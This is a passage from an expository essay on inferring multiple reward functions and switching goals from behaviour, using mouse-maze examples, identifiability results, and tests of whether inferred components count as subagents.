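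Their components differ in how the environment responds to an action, whereas ours share one environment and differ in their policies. We can still use the theorem if we ignore the actions and treat each policy as a random process over positions. From cell 4, for example, the water component moves to cell 5 with probability 0.9 and the nest component with probability 0.1. But the theorem also requires both components to visit some state where they differ, and components with different goals may rarely visit the same states. Over a long walk, each of ours spends only about 0.12 percent of its steps in cell 4, and at least one of them visits each other cell even less often.

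If the label can change during a recording, the steps in the corridor form an ordinary hidden Markov model, because each component has the same probabilities in every cell. For $m$ possible actions, Allman and colleagues prove that $2k+1$ consecutive steps identify almost every such model, provided that

$$\binom{k+m-1}{m-1} \ge K$$

Three steps are enough with two actions and two components. An earlier proof by Petrie excludes switching matrices that have no inverse. These include the matrix with a 0.5 chance of changing goal at each step, which made switching indistinguishable from blending.

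In a maze, an animal's action depends on its position as well as on the hidden component. The closest case Allman and colleagues mention is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on a hidden label, and in 2009 they knew of no identifiability results for it.

All these results also need some outside information about the number of components, $K$. Allman et al. and Kausik et al. take $K$ as known, and *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) assumes that the researcher knows either $K$ or a measure of how quickly the slowest process becomes independent of its starting state. If goals vary continuously between demonstrations, there is no finite $K$. For latent-variable models with flexible distributions of this sort, *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) shows that exact identifiability fails almost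 everywhere, but the ambiguity shrinks very quickly as the number of observed variables grows.

Even if we know the policies exactly, we can't be sure which one produced a particular walk. If an animal steps right, right and left, the water component's responsibility is 0.9, however many other walks we have seen. Only a longer recording of the same walk could resolve the uncertainty.

### A reward for every policy

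Now suppose we know a component's policy exactly and want its reward. The mathematics is simplest for the version of the Boltzmann policy that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the value of a state and the policy are

$$V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \qquad\qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

Taking the logarithm of the policy and writing $Q$ as the reward plus the discounted future value gives

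$$r(s,a) = \ln\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

If we knew $V$, we would know the reward, but the policy places no restriction on $V$. To see this, choose any function $v$ of the state and define a reward by

$$r(s,a) = \ln\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

If $v$ is the value function for this reward, then $Q(s,a) = \ln\pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1,

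$$\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} = v(s) + \ln\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)$$

So $v$ satisfies the equation for the value function. Since that equation has only one solution, $v$ is the value function and $\pi$ is the optimal policy. This is the central result of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). It holds for every policy that gives each action a positive probability, and for every choice of $v$.

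Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The corridor has 14 state–action rewards, but a policy has only seven independent numbers, one per cell. The other seven are the values of $v$. In the labyrinth, a policy fixes 381 numbers for 508 rewards, leaving 127 free. HIQL defines value without the bonus for randomness, but it has the same ambiguity in the form of a free number $c(s)$ in each state.

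A wheeled toy with no goals has a worn wheel, so in every cell of the corridor it turns right 70 percent of the time and left 30 percent. The table shows two rewards that make this behaviour optimal when $\gamma = 0.9$. The first uses $v = 0$ everywhere, and the second uses $v = 10$ in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Reward with $v=0$ | Reward with $v=10$ in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 1, into the wall | −1.20 | −0.20 |
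| Right from cell 1 | −0.36 | 9.64 |
| Left from cell 2, into cell 1 | −1.20 | −10.20 |
| Any other step left | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Any other step right | −0.36 | −0.36 |

In the second reward, the extra penalty for entering cell 1 cancels the discounted extra rewards that follow, so they have no effect on the toy agent's choices. A researcher who saw only this reward might wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes entering cell 1 and likes leaving it. The first reward is the logarithm of the policy, which Rawat and Rust call a trivial estimator because it fits any observed behaviour perfectly.

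The two rewards imply different behaviour once the environment changes. Suppose a step left from cell 2 now sends the toy to cell 7. Under the first reward, the toy should still take that step 30 percent of the time. Under the second, it should do so less than once in 10,000 times, because the penalty remains but the step no longer leads to the reward for leaving cell 1.

Rawat and Rust, however, cite research showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. For instance, if we add a known bonus for drinking and leave the layout unchanged, all these rewards predict the same change in behaviour, because the terms containing $v$ still cancel.

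The result applies to each component separately. For any $K$ policies that give every action positive probability, and any switching rule, the formula gives $K$ rewards that reproduce those policies. Each set of $K$ rewards also implies $K$ policies, so $K$ unrestricted state–action rewards can fit the same behaviour as $K$ arbitrary policies.

HIQL uses unrestricted rewards, so the best likelihood it can reach is that of a hidden Markov model with $K$ tables of action probabilities and no rewards. Zhu and colleagues predict mouse behaviour better with two components than with one, which supports the idea that the mice have more than one mode of behaviour, but not that each mode pursues a reward. A good fit would be harder to get by accident with a subgoal model, because for a given $\beta$, a component with one rewarded cell can have only seven different policies in the corridor.

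### Restricting the rewards

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then have the same reward, so subtracting the formula for one action from the formula for another removes both $r$ and $v(s)$:

$$\ln\pi(a \mid s) - \ln\pi(b \mid s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,b]\big)$$

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists exactly when some $v$ solves all these equations. In the corridor, let $d_i$ be the logarithm of the odds of stepping right from cell $i$. Working through the seven cells shows that a solution exists only if

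$$d_1+d_3+d_5+d_7 = d_2+d_4+d_6$$

In the toy example, every $d_i$ is 0.85, so the left side is 3.39 and the right side is 2.54, and no state-only reward explains the behaviour. Our water component fails too, which confirms that giving it the same probabilities in every cell was a simplification. The labyrinth has 381 equations for 127 unknowns, so a policy that came close to solving them would be fairly good evidence for a state-only reward. Estimated policies always contain some error, so Cao and colleagues suggest using the $v$ that comes closest to solving the equations.

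A solution may still not be unique. In a deterministic environment, call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The reward is unique, up to an added constant, only if a chain of such links connects all the states. In the corridor, cell 2 links cells 1 and 3, cell 3 links cells 2 and 4, and so on, so these links connect odd cells only to odd cells and even cells only to even cells. The wall connects the two sets, because an animal in cell 1 can either walk into it and stay there or move to cell 2. If the walls at cells 1 and 6 instead bounced the animal into the neighbouring cell, we could add 1 to the reward in every even cell and subtract $1/\gamma$ in every odd cell without changing the animal's behaviour.

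The assumption can also be wrong, as it probably was for the mice that valued arriving at the water port more than staying there.

Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction that set the reward for stopping to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the choices perfectly while giving the wrong rewards.

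A second environment gives us more information without restricting the form of the reward. Suppose the same reward $r$ produces policy $\pi$ in one environment and $\tilde\pi$ in another, with value functions $v$ and $\tilde v$. Setting the two formulas for $r$ equal gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a] - v(s) - \gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde v(s') \mid s,a] + \tilde v(s)$$

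We know the left side, and only $v$ and $\tilde v$ are unknown. Two versions of the labyrinth would provide 508 equations for 254 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Policies for two known discount factors in one environment can do the same. But if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

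With several components, renaming is no longer harmless here, because a researcher has to match the components found in one environment with those found in the other and might pair "thirsty" with "tired". The labyrinth has more equations than unknowns, so the researcher would probably discover the mistake when no single reward fit both policies. In the corridor there are 14 equations for 14 unknowns, so a wrong match could easily go unnoticed.

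Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can also identify a reward that stays the same throughout. If an agent plans for a fixed number of steps and we know the value of each final state, the way its policy changes as the end approaches can reveal the reward. For an animal that starts at the nest, seven steps would be enough. But the proof depends on a constant reward, an assumption that switching methods drop. Without it, a change in the animal's policy might come from the deadline or from a new goal.

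### One agent whose state includes its mode

We can also describe a switching animal as a single agent with one reward. Let its state be the pair $(s,z)$, where $s$ is its position and $z$ is its current mode, such as thirsty or tired. The position changes as before and the mode follows the switching matrix:

$$P(s',z' \mid s,z,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Lambda_{zz'}$$

The fourteen-state corridor example worked the same way, except that an observer could see the animal's mode, which was whether it had drunk. Here only the animal knows its mode.

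The two descriptions imply different planning, because a single agent has the foresight that separate components lack. With the bonus for randomness, its values satisfy

$$V(s,k) = \ln\sum_a \exp\Big(r(s,k,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_j\Lambda_{kj}\,V(s',j)\Big)$$

For separate components, $V(s',k)$ replaces the sum over $j$.

Suppose a resting animal can lie down in the nest, where comfort is worth 0.05 per step, or in cell 6, next to the water, where it is worth 0.03. At each step it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty, and a drink $d$ steps away is then worth $0.9^d$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore noise in its choices and anything that happens after the drink. A resting component that plans as if it will rest forever values the nest at $0.05/0.1 = 0.50$ and cell 6 at 0.30, so it chooses the nest. A single agent that expects thirst values a resting place with comfort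 $u$ at

$$\frac{u + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^d}{1-0.9 \times 0.9}$$

This is 0.51 for the nest and 0.58 for cell 6, so the agent rests nearer the water.

An observer who sees the animal resting in cell 6 still can't tell which description is right. Perhaps the animal plans for thirst, or perhaps it just finds cell 6 more comfortable. The log-policy formula shows that this ambiguity is general. For any component policies, any switching matrix and any function $v(s,k)$, the single agent behaves identically if its reward is

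$$r(s,k,a) = \ln\pi_k(a \mid s) + v(s,k) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_j\Lambda_{kj}\,v(s',j)$$

As long as the environment and the switching rate stay the same, both descriptions give every recording the same probability, so more recordings won't help distinguish them.

Changing the switching rate or the water's location can help distinguish an agent that plans for thirst from an animal that simply likes cell 6, because the rewards should stay the same while the expected future changes. The switching rate appears only in the single agent's equation. If experimenters made thirst rarer, the agent that plans for it should return to the nest once the chance of thirst per step fell below about 6 percent, while the animal that likes cell 6 should stay. Moving the water next to the nest should have a similar effect.

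In such a test, the first condition has to determine the rewards, through a restriction or a further environment, because if $v$ can be chosen freely, it could fit almost any response. The animal also needs time to learn the new rate. Resting near the water only when thirst is likely would be evidence against components that plan in isolation. Ignoring the chance of thirst would be weaker evidence for them, because a single agent that heavily discounts the future would ignore it too.

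### Memory instead of hidden modes

A single agent can also change its behaviour because its reward depends on what has already happened. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) represents such a reward with a "reward machine", a small memory that updates when the agent reaches certain kinds of place and determines the reward for each place.

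In the corridor, the memory could have two states, "needs water" and "has drunk". Reaching the water in the "needs water" state earns a reward of 1 and changes the memory to "has drunk". Reaching the nest in the "has drunk" state earns 1 and changes it back. Combining the memory with the animal's position gives an ordinary Markov decision process, the same fourteen-state corridor as before. Unlike a hidden mode, the memory never changes at random, so an observer who knows the machine can work out its state from the recording.

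Topper and colleagues infer a machine from demonstrations by making random changes to a candidate, with changes for the worse becoming less likely to be accepted as the search continues. They tested the method on three grids. In one, an agent that gets wet can dry itself with a towel before it recharges. In another, it delivers coffee to an office. The third has weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2. Under the true rewards, policies based on the inferred machines earned averages of 1.0, 0.68 and 2.0, while the noisy demonstrators earned 1.0, 0.55 and 1.37.

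The method learned enough to perform the tasks well, but the researchers gave it the number of memory states and the possible reward values. A high score also doesn't show that it found the right machine.

In principle, memory can replace any hidden mode. The forward pass uses an animal's earlier steps to compute $w_k$, the probability that component $k$ is active now. The probability of the next action is then

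$$P(a_t \mid \text{history}) = \sum_k w_k(\text{history})\,\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$$

An agent that had no modes but remembered its whole history could use these probabilities directly. For example, if the chance of keeping the same goal is 0.9, both this agent and the switching animal step right again with probability 0.81 after three steps right in the corridor. Any given recording would be as likely to come from one as from the other. The log-policy formula also gives a reward function for the agent without modes if the history is treated as the state.

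Behaviour in one environment cannot prove that a hidden mode exists, because an agent without modes could behave identically by following a rule for every possible history. The switching model is far simpler, since it needs only two policies and a few switching probabilities. That simplicity is a good reason to prefer it, though it does not fit the behaviour any better.

### Goals and mistakes

Preferring simple explanations helps less in separating an agent's goals from its mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward plus a "planner", a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

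Suppose an animal always walks to the water. It might want water and plan well, want to avoid water and always choose the worst action for that purpose, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last two accounts, though they seem absurd, are not much more complicated than the first. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. A program for the first account needs only a few more instructions to produce the second, by reversing both the reward and the planner. It also needs only a few more to produce the third, by computing the animal's policy and attaching it to a planner that ignores rewards.

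They also argue that the sensible account of a human is probably longer than some of the absurd ones, because it has to specify many biases in detail and the policy doesn't determine those details. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they present it as a conjecture. The whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that gives any chosen account the shortest program.

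Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem, although it can for $v$. An animal that tries to avoid water but always picks the worst action for that goal behaves like a competent water-seeker in every environment.

The number of rewards is uncertain for the same reason. Two policies could come from two rewards and one planner, or from one reward and two planners. When the animal walks to the nest, it may want the nest, or it may still want water and be planning badly. More realistically, an animal that walks less steadily when tired can appear to have two goals when it has only one.

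Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals from behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Researchers can build such assumptions into their methods, as they already do when they assume a Boltzmann policy.

One could also object that the absurd accounts are simple only because they reuse parts of the sensible one. If the shortest program for an animal's policy works by planning a route to water, then a planner that "ignores rewards" still contains that search for water. We could examine how the program works instead of relying on which part is labelled "reward". This is a reasonable answer to the planner that ignores rewards, but a weaker one to the reversed account, which runs the same search with both signs changed.

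*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows how much the right assumption about planning can help in inferring rewards. In one example, a rational driver behind a slower car merges in the same way whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they want to go fast, but stays in lane if they don't care about speed, so an observer can learn more about the reward from the short-sighted driver.

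They then simulated several kinds of bias in 20 random environments, with 64 possible rewards in each. Given 30 recorded steps and a correct model of the bias, every kind except a distorted sensitivity to gains and losses could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. But treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength could still do better than one that assumed only noise.

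These experiments don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the simulated observer already knew, at least roughly, how the person planned. But they do suggest that an animal's planning is worth studying separately. Researchers could offer a mouse drinks of known sizes at known distances, estimate how heavily it discounts delay, and use that estimate when inferring rewards from the rest of its behaviour. They would still have to assume that a thirsty mouse prefers more water to less, which the mouse's choices alone could not confirm.

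## When an inferred component is a subagent

Suppose a model with two rewards predicts a mouse's steps better than a model with one. It is tempting to conclude that the mouse contains two agents, one that wants water and one that wants to go home. The argument has three steps:

1. A model with several reward functions fits the behaviour best.
2. Therefore several components, each with its own reward, produce the behaviour.
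3. Therefore the animal contains several agents.

The second step is doubtful, because an extra component can improve the fit by compensating for an error elsewhere in the model. The third step needs the unstated premise that anything whose behaviour fits a reward function is an agent pursuing that reward. This premise is false, because every policy that gives each action a positive probability fits some reward function, including the policy of the wheeled toy with the worn wheel. Without the premise, the argument shows at most that the animal has several modes of behaviour.

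Four tests from the literature on agency can help judge whether it is useful to treat a part of an agent as pursuing its own goals. Most were meant for whole agents, so applying them to a part takes some care.

### Goals and mechanisms

One test is whether describing the component by its goal predicts its behaviour better than describing it as a mechanism. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list. For example, if a picture has 900 dots printed in alternating runs of ten black and ten white, listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the runs and listing the misprints takes fewer bits, unless there are too many misprints.

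Attributing goals to a system can also shorten the description of its behavior. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off according to one simple rule. Predicting the computer's moves cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of rounds. An observer who assumes it is trying to win can make a good guess much more quickly.

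In the mouse labyrinth, a table that lists one of four actions for each of the 127 positions takes $127 \times 2 = 254$ bits. An observer who already has a map and can work out shortest routes could replace the table with the name of the goal, which takes about 7 bits. This saves bits only if the goal is simple, because an unrestricted reward contains more numbers than the policy it explains. In the corridor, the goal "go to the water" is no shorter than the policy "step right".

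Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a probability. They start with even odds that a system is an agent, which acts to reach a goal, or a device, which only reacts to its inputs. After observing a path $\tau$, the probability of an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid \text{agent})}{P(\tau \mid \text{agent}) + P(\tau \mid \text{device})}$$

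In the experiments, an agent heads for one of four balloons on a grid and sometimes makes mistakes. A device reacts only to its own last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of three paths, where a lower value means a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent with one goal | Agent that can switch goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | not reported |
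| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | not reported |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 | 30.3 |

The straight path has a 0.999 probability of coming from an agent. The path with two destinations is more likely to come from a device if we assume an agent can have only one goal, but much more likely to come from an agent if the goal can change. Orseau and colleagues treat this as one agent that changed goals. Their calculation compares agents with devices, not one agent with several, so we can't use it to determine how many agents there are.

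To test a single component, a researcher would have to compare goals with mechanisms for that component's steps alone. This can go wrong if the same steps determine the labels. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how much better the best-fitting Boltzmann policy for a given goal predicts it than random guessing does. For one decision with $m$ options, the score is

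$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{m}\right]$$

A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, while one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum. If an animal instead chooses left or right by coin toss at every step, a researcher could assign every step right to a water component and every step left to a nest component. Each component would then score 0.69, although the animal has no goals.

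The result also depends on which mechanisms the observer considers. If the cheese were always on the right, a toy that could only turn right would also score 0.69. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes the stricter condition that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. This rules out a thermostat, which Dennett allows as a borderline case. A thirst component would meet the condition if it explained walking, digging and pressing a lever, but not if it explained only steps to the right.

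### Responding to changed effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They argue that an observer must therefore ask what a system would do in other circumstances, as well as what it does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't trying to stop the water, and it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

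One of their examples is a mouse on ice that can step left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, the two chances swap. A mouse that has learned about the change and wants the cheese should now choose left.

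Kenton and colleagues also use changes like these to separate means from ends. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means. This is the same kind of experiment as leaving the water on permanently to find out why an animal visits the nest.

Their algorithm then groups each decision with the goals it responds to, and treats decisions that share a goal as belonging to one agent. Suppose researchers change how much water is available to the animal that chooses where to rest before it becomes thirsty. The algorithm would report one agent if the animal's choice of resting place responds, because its resting and drinking decisions then share a goal, and two if only its drinking responds. The foresight test in the previous section can therefore help decide whether components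 count as separate agents under this definition, although a single short-sighted animal would also count as two.

The grouping rule can also make the opposite mistake. When a person and a robot assistant have exactly the same goal, the algorithm merges them into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is wrong. The number of agents it finds also depends on which variables the model includes. In an actor-critic system, one part of a learning program chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they model both parts and one agent when they leave out the details, and they consider both descriptions accurate. MacDermott and colleagues object that a researcher must decide by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them, and that relabelling the variables can change whether the algorithm finds an agent.

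The test is also hard to apply to part of an animal. If a thirsty mouse takes a new route when its usual path is blocked, the mouse as a whole has adapted, but the thirst component may have contributed only the destination, while the map and the route planning serve every goal the mouse has. To show that the component adapts by itself, researchers would need evidence from inside the animal, such as evidence that it learns separately for water and for home.

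### Protecting future influence

Agents with different goals often try to limit what the others can do. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie argues that a person is more like a population of bargaining agents than a hierarchy with someone in command. Its chapter *The Warp in How We Evaluate the Future* gives the examples of Ulysses facing the Sirens and of Coleridge, who moved in with his doctor for protection against his opium habit. Both expected to want something later that they did not yet want. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006), Ainslie argues that a currently dominant option must include a way to hold off incompatible options that are likely to become dominant later.

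These conflicts can arise when a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Suppose a reward of size $A$ that is $D$ hours away is worth $A/(1+D)$. A cigarette is worth 4 when smoked, and not smoking it brings a benefit of 10 two hours later. Ten hours before the cigarette, the values are $4/11 = 0.36$ and $10/13 = 0.77$, so the smoker prefers not to smoke. When the cigarette is at hand, the values are 4 and $10/3 = 3.33$, so the smoker lights it. The preference reverses about 20 minutes before the cigarette is at hand. With exponential discounting, as in the models described earlier, it would never reverse, because each hour of waiting changes both values by the same factor.

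The smoker can throw the cigarettes away in the morning. They can also treat each choice as a precedent, which Ainslie compares to a prisoner's dilemma between successive choices. If smoking now means smoking again in four and eight hours, the three cigarettes together are worth $4 + 0.80 + 0.44 = 5.24$, and the three benefits of not smoking are worth $3.33 + 1.43 + 0.91 = 5.67$, so the smoker prefers to abstain even with a cigarette at hand.

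The switching methods can't represent such precautions, because each of their components plans as if it will stay in control and so has no reason to defend that control. A strategic component would predict what the others will do and judge the results by its own reward. Let $W_k(s,j)$ be the value of state $s$ to component $k$ while component $j$ is in control:

$$W_k(s,j) = \sum_a \pi_j(a \mid s)\Big[r_k(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_l \Lambda_{jl}\,W_k(s',l)\Big]$$

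Component $j$ chooses the actions, but $k$'s reward determines their value. Suppose a health component is in control in the morning and has an 0.8 chance of losing control to a craving component in the evening. Smoking then would be worth 4 to the craving component and −10 to the health component, and throwing the cigarettes away costs 1. Different planners would act differently in the morning:

- A health component that expects to stay in control keeps the cigarettes, because it doesn't expect to smoke them.
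- A single agent that counts the reward of whichever mode is active also keeps them, because it expects to gain $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ from smoking.
- A strategic health component throws them away, because keeping them has an expected cost of 8.

A smoker might also throw cigarettes away just because they dislike having them in the house. Reducing the chance of a craving could help distinguish these explanations. The strategic component should stop throwing cigarettes away once that chance falls below 0.1, but someone who dislikes having them around should continue.

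However, taking precautions against future behaviour doesn't show that another agent causes it. A sleepwalker may lock the front door before going to bed without thinking of the sleepwalking as a rival with its own plans. The evidence for two agents would be stronger if the craving component also planned ahead, for example by hiding a spare packet so that it wouldn't be thrown out in the morning. The comparison with bargaining is also imperfect, because a later self can't reward or punish an earlier one that no longer exists. The smoker's belief that one cigarette predicts more may be enough to explain the self-control.

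### A committee with vetoes

The last test concerns the preferences of the whole agent. Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that some sensible preferences fit a committee but not a single utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

The argument starts with someone who prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes both toppings together even more, but won't swap either topping for the other. A trader can't exploit this person by selling them a series of swaps that ends where it began, because they would refuse at least one of the swaps. A utility function would have to assign the two toppings equal utility, and someone with that utility function would be willing to swap them.

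A committee of two can represent these preferences if each member has a veto. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom, so their utilities are $(0,0)$ for cheese, $(1,0)$ for pepperoni, $(0,1)$ for mushroom and $(1,1)$ for both. The committee accepts a change if at least one member gains and neither loses. It therefore adds a topping to plain cheese but never replaces one topping with the other.

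Wentworth generalises this to any finite set of options whose preferences contain no cycles. Each member has a utility function, chosen so that one option is preferred to another exactly when it gives every member at least as much utility and at least one member more. The smallest number of members that works is the order dimension, which is 2 in the pizza example.

The argument also covers preferences that depend on the past. A person may prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Splitting "New York" into two states, one for each route, makes the preferences consistent. The person can't move directly between these states and so has no preference between them, which means a committee can again represent the preferences. A financial market behaves similarly, because earlier trades determine each trader's current wealth. Since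 human behaviour also depends on the past, Wentworth suggests that people act roughly like committees of utility maximisers.

Four years later, Wentworth withdrew part of this argument. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the committee members would do better by making a contract that turns them into a single utility maximiser. They imagine two people, John and David, choosing a pizza together:

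| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John vetoes changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes changes from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni to it.

Suppose that on 60 evenings they have mushroom and can change to anchovy, and on 30 evenings they have anchovy and can change to pepperoni. With both vetoes, they eat mushroom 60 times and anchovy 30 times, and each person gets a total utility of 150. Under the contract, David gives up his veto and John gives up his on a random half of the evenings. They then eat each topping about 30 times, and each person's expected total rises to 180. The net effect is that pepperoni replaces about half of the mushroom.

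Wentworth and Lorell generalise the argument in two steps. First, if the committee prefers option B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, a random contract can replace some A with B while keeping the frequency of C the same, so the members have a reason to change their rules. Second, if there is no such set of options, the options fall into groups. The committee has no preference between options within a group, and it prefers every option in one group to every option in the next. Numbering these groups in order gives a utility function. So only a committee that already acts like a single utility maximiser has no reason to make a contract.

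They list several weaknesses in the argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which makes sense mainly if evolution or a designer sets the rules in advance. If they expect different offers, there may be no contract they both like. The argument also works only if they can keep their promises. Two people can write a contract, but a thirsty mouse may have no way to commit itself to what it will do when it is tired. If the parts of an animal can't make binding agreements, a committee with vetoes could last.

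Even if the original argument succeeds, it proves only that a committee could represent the preferences, not that the agent contains one. The argument from a good fit has the same limitation. For example, someone may refuse to swap toppings because they don't know which they prefer. The order dimension doesn't measure the number of real members either, because two members with identical tastes would share a coordinate.

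The methods in earlier sections don't infer this kind of committee. A blend with fixed weights adds its rewards into a single reward. In a switching animal, one component has control at a time and the others can't veto it, so the animal leaves the nest when thirsty and returns when tired. A committee would block both moves if each made one member worse off.

Researchers could look for vetoes by offering an animal swaps between two benefits, such as warmth and water. If it refuses to give up some of either one for more of the other, it may have a committee's preferences, or it may just dislike change. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could offer slightly more of both benefits. A committee should accept any such improvement, however small, while an animal that dislikes change should sometimes refuse.

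### Five cases

In the first case, the demonstrations come from different drivers. Each driver is an agent but not a subagent, because the drivers are not parts of a larger agent. The methods can recover different driving styles, but the number of styles can differ from the number of drivers. In Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' experiment, one person supplied all four styles. A record of who was driving would be an easier way to determine the number of drivers than a better model. To find out whether a style reflects a goal or a habit, researchers could change the effects of driving that way, for example by adding a toll to a driver's usual route.

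The second case, the mouse's thirst, has the best evidence among the animal examples. Mice that had enough to drink showed no "thirsty" component, which supports a link between the component and the need for water. But the fitted models all use a single maze layout, so they can't show how the component responds when the effects of the mouse's actions change. Researchers could move the water port, let the mice learn its new position and check whether only the behaviour labelled "thirsty" changes. They could also give a thirsty mouse a door that it can close with a little effort, temporarily blocking its way home. A component that protects its influence should close the door if it expects to lose control before the mouse has drunk enough. A single agent that plans for its later needs would have no reason to keep itself from going home when tired.

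The third case is a robot arm whose movements split into phases of approaching, grasping and carrying. People operated the arm by remote control, so any goals in the recordings were probably theirs. The segments had fairly sharp boundaries, but that doesn't show that each phase has its own goal. Researchers could test this by fixing the object to the table, which would make grasping useless. If the operators knew this and stopped grasping, they had been grasping only to carry the object. Each phase also ends once its task is done. If the approach phase were a subagent protecting its own influence, we would expect it to delay the grasp.

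An inferred subgoal, such as a corner on the quadrotor's path, is easier to judge. The four corners describe the route concisely, so the pattern is real in Dennett's sense. But a subgoal is something an agent pursues, not a part of the agent that pursues it. A person carried the quadrotor while it was switched off, so no part of it could have been heading for a corner. Even if an experiment showed that an animal wants a subgoal for its own sake, the subgoal would be a final goal of the whole animal, and researchers would still need evidence that a separate part pursues it.

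In the last case, a smoker throws away the cigarettes. Unlike in the other cases, acting on one set of preferences limits what the smoker can later do to satisfy another. But someone with a single set of preferences who regards the craving as a malfunction could do the same. Researchers could offer smokers a box with a time lock and measure how much they would pay to lock their cigarettes in it in the morning and to open it in the evening. They could also vary how strong a craving smokers expect, and check whether smokers in the middle of a craving take steps to prevent the next morning's clear-out. Such steps would be the best evidence that both sides plan.

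### Parts or changing needs

The case for treating components as subagents is strongest when they interfere with one another. A smoker who pays to lock the cigarettes away and later pays to get them back ends up with the same cigarettes and less money. Describing the smoker as two parts, each with a fairly stable aim, would explain both payments. It would also predict new behaviour, such as which commitment devices the smoker will buy and when the smoker will try to get round those devices. If we described the smoker as having a single set of preferences, we would have to change those preferences every few hours.

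Being able to describe a person as one agent doesn't by itself count against describing them as several subagents. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same data, one using a simple pattern that leaves a lot of noise and the other using a complicated pattern that leaves less. Both can get rich, so both patterns are real. Similarly, it may be useful to describe a smoker as one agent when predicting where they will work next year, and as two subagents when predicting what they will do with a packet of cigarettes tonight. Dennett also doesn't require each pattern to have a separate structure in the brain, so a subagent doesn't need its own patch of neurons.

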